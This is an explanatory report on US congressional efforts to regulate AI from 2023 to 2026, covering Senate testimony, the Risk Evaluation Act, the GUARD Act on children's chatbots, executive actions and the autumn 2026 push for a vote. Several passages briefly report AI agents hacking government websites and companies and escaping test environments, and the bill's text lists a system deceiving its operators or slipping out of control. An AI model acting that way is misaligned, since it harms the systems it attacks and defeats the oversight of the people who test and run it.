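Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she left when he returned days later. She told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AI as capable as people, and that competition and money put pressure on their internal safeguards. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, saw the same pressure in how companies reward their staff, since launching a product helps a career much more than carefully studying its training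 data and possible harms.

William Saunders told the subcommittee that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He thought that AGI might arrive in as little as three years, or by September 2027, and that OpenAI had put speed of release ahead of rigorous testing.

He also gave the hearing's most specific account of a security failure. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). He told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4, though he did not say that anyone had. The licence to deploy that Smith had favoured would have come too late to prevent such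 a theft.

Outsiders can learn of such problems only if employees are free to report them. Saunders pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and few of the dangerous things an AI company might do were illegal. He wanted legal protection for employees who raised safety concerns, a government office with the expertise to receive them, and independent testing of advanced models. OpenAI had made the issue more urgent by asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice that reporters exposed in May 2024.

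David Evan Harris, an adviser to a California group that works on technology and democracy, called voluntary self-regulation a myth. He had worked at Meta on election integrity and responsible AI, and the company had since broken up both teams. Companies can drop voluntary commitments in the same way. Harris asked the senators to turn their framework into law and argued that it was not too late. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, says the other witnesses took a similar view of the timing.

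Toner and Mitchell asked for less than a licensing system. Both wanted protection for whistleblowers. Mitchell also wanted government support for research on how training data affects a system's behavior, and better documentation by companies. Toner wanted transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, research on measuring AI, independent auditors, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability rules. Much of Toner's list overlaps with the framework, but Congress could have enacted all of it without giving anyone the power to refuse permission for a model.

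### The end of the 118th Congress

Congress made some progress on individual parts of the framework. In July 2024 the Senate passed, by unanimous consent, a bill Hawley co-sponsored that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves, but the House never voted on it. That December, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create a federal office that would review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The proposed office was closer to the framework's oversight body than anything Blumenthal and Hawley had put into a bill, but the session ended about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

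All of these bills, including S. 1993, lapsed on 3 January 2025, because bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends. Republicans had won control of the Senate in November, so Blumenthal lost the subcommittee chairmanship and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, where any new version of S. 1993 was likely to go.

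## The narrower bills of 2025 and 2026

In the Congress that began in January 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal turned parts of their framework into separate bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced on 29 September 2025, covers the most powerful models. The GUARD Act (S. 3062), introduced a month later, covers children and chatbots. Neither bill would create a licence for AI developers.

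### The Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the numerical threshold that the framework lacked. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number for a reporting requirement, which ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

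A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the law's threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would need about 9.6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

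GPT-4, which the framework gives as an example of a model whose developer should need a licence, would also be exempt. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is also below the threshold. The bill would exempt the models that worried the senators in 2023, along with almost every start-up, and apply to the much larger models that followed.

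The threshold would become less useful with time. Amodei told the subcommittee in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. At that rate, after seven years a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with less than 1% of the computing power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

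Developers above the threshold would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to give the department the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how they built it. The department would test for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and a system's attempts to deceive its operators. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

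The bill does not require a model to pass these tests before release. It bans deployment by anyone who is not "in compliance with subsection (a)", which only requires developers to take part and supply materials. If the testers found that the trillion-parameter model gave a novice serious help with making a pathogen, this bill would still let a developer that had cooperated release the model the next day.

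A developer that refuses to hand over the weights and releases the model anyway would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, or at least $30 million after 30 days. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in little more than a day, so the minimum alone might not deter it. But the bill sets no maximum, and a court could impose a larger penalty.

This is closer to registration with an inspection than to licensing. But the bill does not define "participate", and it gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests. Officials could argue that a developer is not in compliance until the tests are finished, so slow testing could delay a release that the department has no power to refuse.

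The bill also settles two questions that the framework left open. It defines "deploying" a system as giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody, expressly including open-source release. A company could therefore use a covered model internally without breaching the ban. It would still have to take part in the testing program, which applies to developers whether or not they release anything, but the department could not order it to stop using the model.

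That gap matters more now that companies rely on their own unreleased models. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The senators had postponed licensing. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. In it, the secretary would have to use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", outline ways to monitor AI hardware automatically, and say whether oversight needs a new agency. The program would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Congress would not have to act on any of this, and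 the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which could leave nine months of testing before the first plan was due. That is little time to gather evidence for a permanent system, though the secretary would have to update the plan every year.

The sponsors' main argument is that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a 2026 letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Government testers can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which most companies cannot see. Testing first would also help Congress decide what a licence should require, which the framework left out.

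Opponents of AI regulation mostly warn that it would slow American companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and at the September hearing the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. This objection is weaker against the Risk Evaluation Act than against a licence, because the Act lets a developer that cooperates release what it likes.

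The bill would create a second place from which a model's weights could be stolen, but it sets no rules for how the department must store or return them. Its definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which describes many ordinary software faults. It also counts the erosion of "healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident, although no laboratory test can measure that. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system counts as a developer, so a university that adapted a very large open-weight model could face the same minimum fine as Google.

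### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, one of the "strict limits" the framework had wanted for children. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it with 18 other senators from both parties, after parents told Congress about children who had harmed or killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

The Judiciary Committee rewrote much of the bill before approving it:

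| | Original, October 2025 | Committee version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of almost any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Offence concerning suicide and violence | Chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce these acts, whatever the user's age | Chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors |
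| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The committee's version defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with its user. To qualify, the chatbot must also respond with apparent affection, respond to emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved they were adults. Typing in a birth date would not be enough, but users could provide a government document or age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system.

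A 14-year-old could still ask a general chatbot for help with algebra, the use that Microsoft's president had defended to Hawley in 2023. The case is harder if she also talks to it every night about her loneliness. If the chatbot remembers her and answers warmly, it may meet the definition of a companion, even if its maker didn't intend it to be one. A cautious company might check every user's age to avoid the risk, and the committee's narrower wording would then make little practical difference.

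All public chatbots, not only companions, would have to disclose that they are machines and that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-injury or violence. The fine would be up to $250,000 per offence, with no prison term. Companies that broke the rules on companions, age checks or disclosures would face civil penalties of up to the same amount. The U.S. attorney general would enforce those rules, and state attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations. The bill does not give families a new right to sue, although Hawley has long supported private lawsuits.

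The committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026. Senator Hawley's office reported that the vote was unanimous (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and Machine Herald (2026), citing Roll Call, gives the count as 22–0.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had attacked the original bill as a surveillance mandate. To keep children out, a company has to make adults prove their age, and some adults will not want to link an identity document to intimate conversations. The committee reduced this problem by limiting the checks to AI companions. Both versions bar companies from sharing or selling the data, or keeping it longer than they need it.

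The free-speech objection is harder to settle. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, which helps the bill's sexual-content provisions. But most conversations with companion chatbots are not sexual, and in 2011 the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have free-speech rights too. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does, early in a suit by Megan Garcia, one of the parents who lobbied for the bill.

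Blumenthal's reply was more political than legal. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, published by his office, he predicted that technology companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to cite the First Amendment, and he urged colleagues to listen to the parents instead. The bill comes closer to a legal answer. Its findings describe protecting children from these companions as a "compelling governmental interest", the standard courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. A court would also ask whether a total ban was necessary when parental consent or safer design might work.

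The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, which makes it eligible for a vote but does not schedule one. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the House passed a package on children's online safety in June by 267 votes to 117, but left out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, that senators considered essential. A Senate committee responded in August with four proposals of its own, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

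### Other laws and executive action

Some parts of the framework became law through other bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Risk Evaluation Act. The Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule four months later.

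In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licences. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

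The description is fair in an important respect, because officials showed that they could keep a finished model off the market. But under the framework, a company would have dealt with an independent body set up by law. The 2026 system grew out of an order that states it does not create such a system, and out of export powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. Companies in 2026 had even less guidance on the grounds for refusal than the senators' vague framework had offered.

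### The push for a vote in autumn 2026

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. AI companies had also disclosed that their agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked government websites and other companies. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. They said these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" that agents could wreak havoc on the country's computer systems.

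The bill might not have prevented the incidents. Reuters reported in December that agents at both companies had got out of test environments, and a ban on deployment does not apply to a model still in testing. Federal testers might have found the danger earlier, but the bill would not have required the companies to fix it.

The letter met opposition from Republican leaders. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and warned that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. The bill was also still in Cruz's Commerce Committee.

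Cruz was working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI developers, and that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models. That power goes further than anything in the Risk Evaluation Act. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, a large concession by supporters of rules like California's.

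The negotiators could not agree on how far to go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected. He had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill the same way in 2023. Meanwhile, Trump and Johnson were meeting AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal had dismissed similar promises as unenforceable three years earlier.

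Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. He had invited Altman, who declined. Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley concentrated on liability, arguing that an agent is a product and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay for the damage. By 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

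Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its emergency room. As Hawley described his plan, the developer would be liable for designing the agent recklessly, and the user for deploying it recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, and much of the evidence for that would be inside the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers. The hospital would then have to show that the agent caused the damage, but not that anyone had been careless. Ohm also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

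Democrats released more proposals on 7 October. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

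### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, promised mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). He was responding to a letter from John Hickenlooper of Colorado that asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" and suggested a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hickenlooper also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

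A few Democrats want a body closer to the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely strength at up to 56 senators. Most bills need 60 votes to advance, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Hawley could be one of them, but his Republican colleagues at the September hearing mostly stayed close to the president's position. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to legislation that Congress has to pass every year. He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's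 opposition.

Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship in January. This will remove one obstacle to the Risk Evaluation Act, but he could still object to unanimous consent. If their bills lapse on 3 January, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce them.
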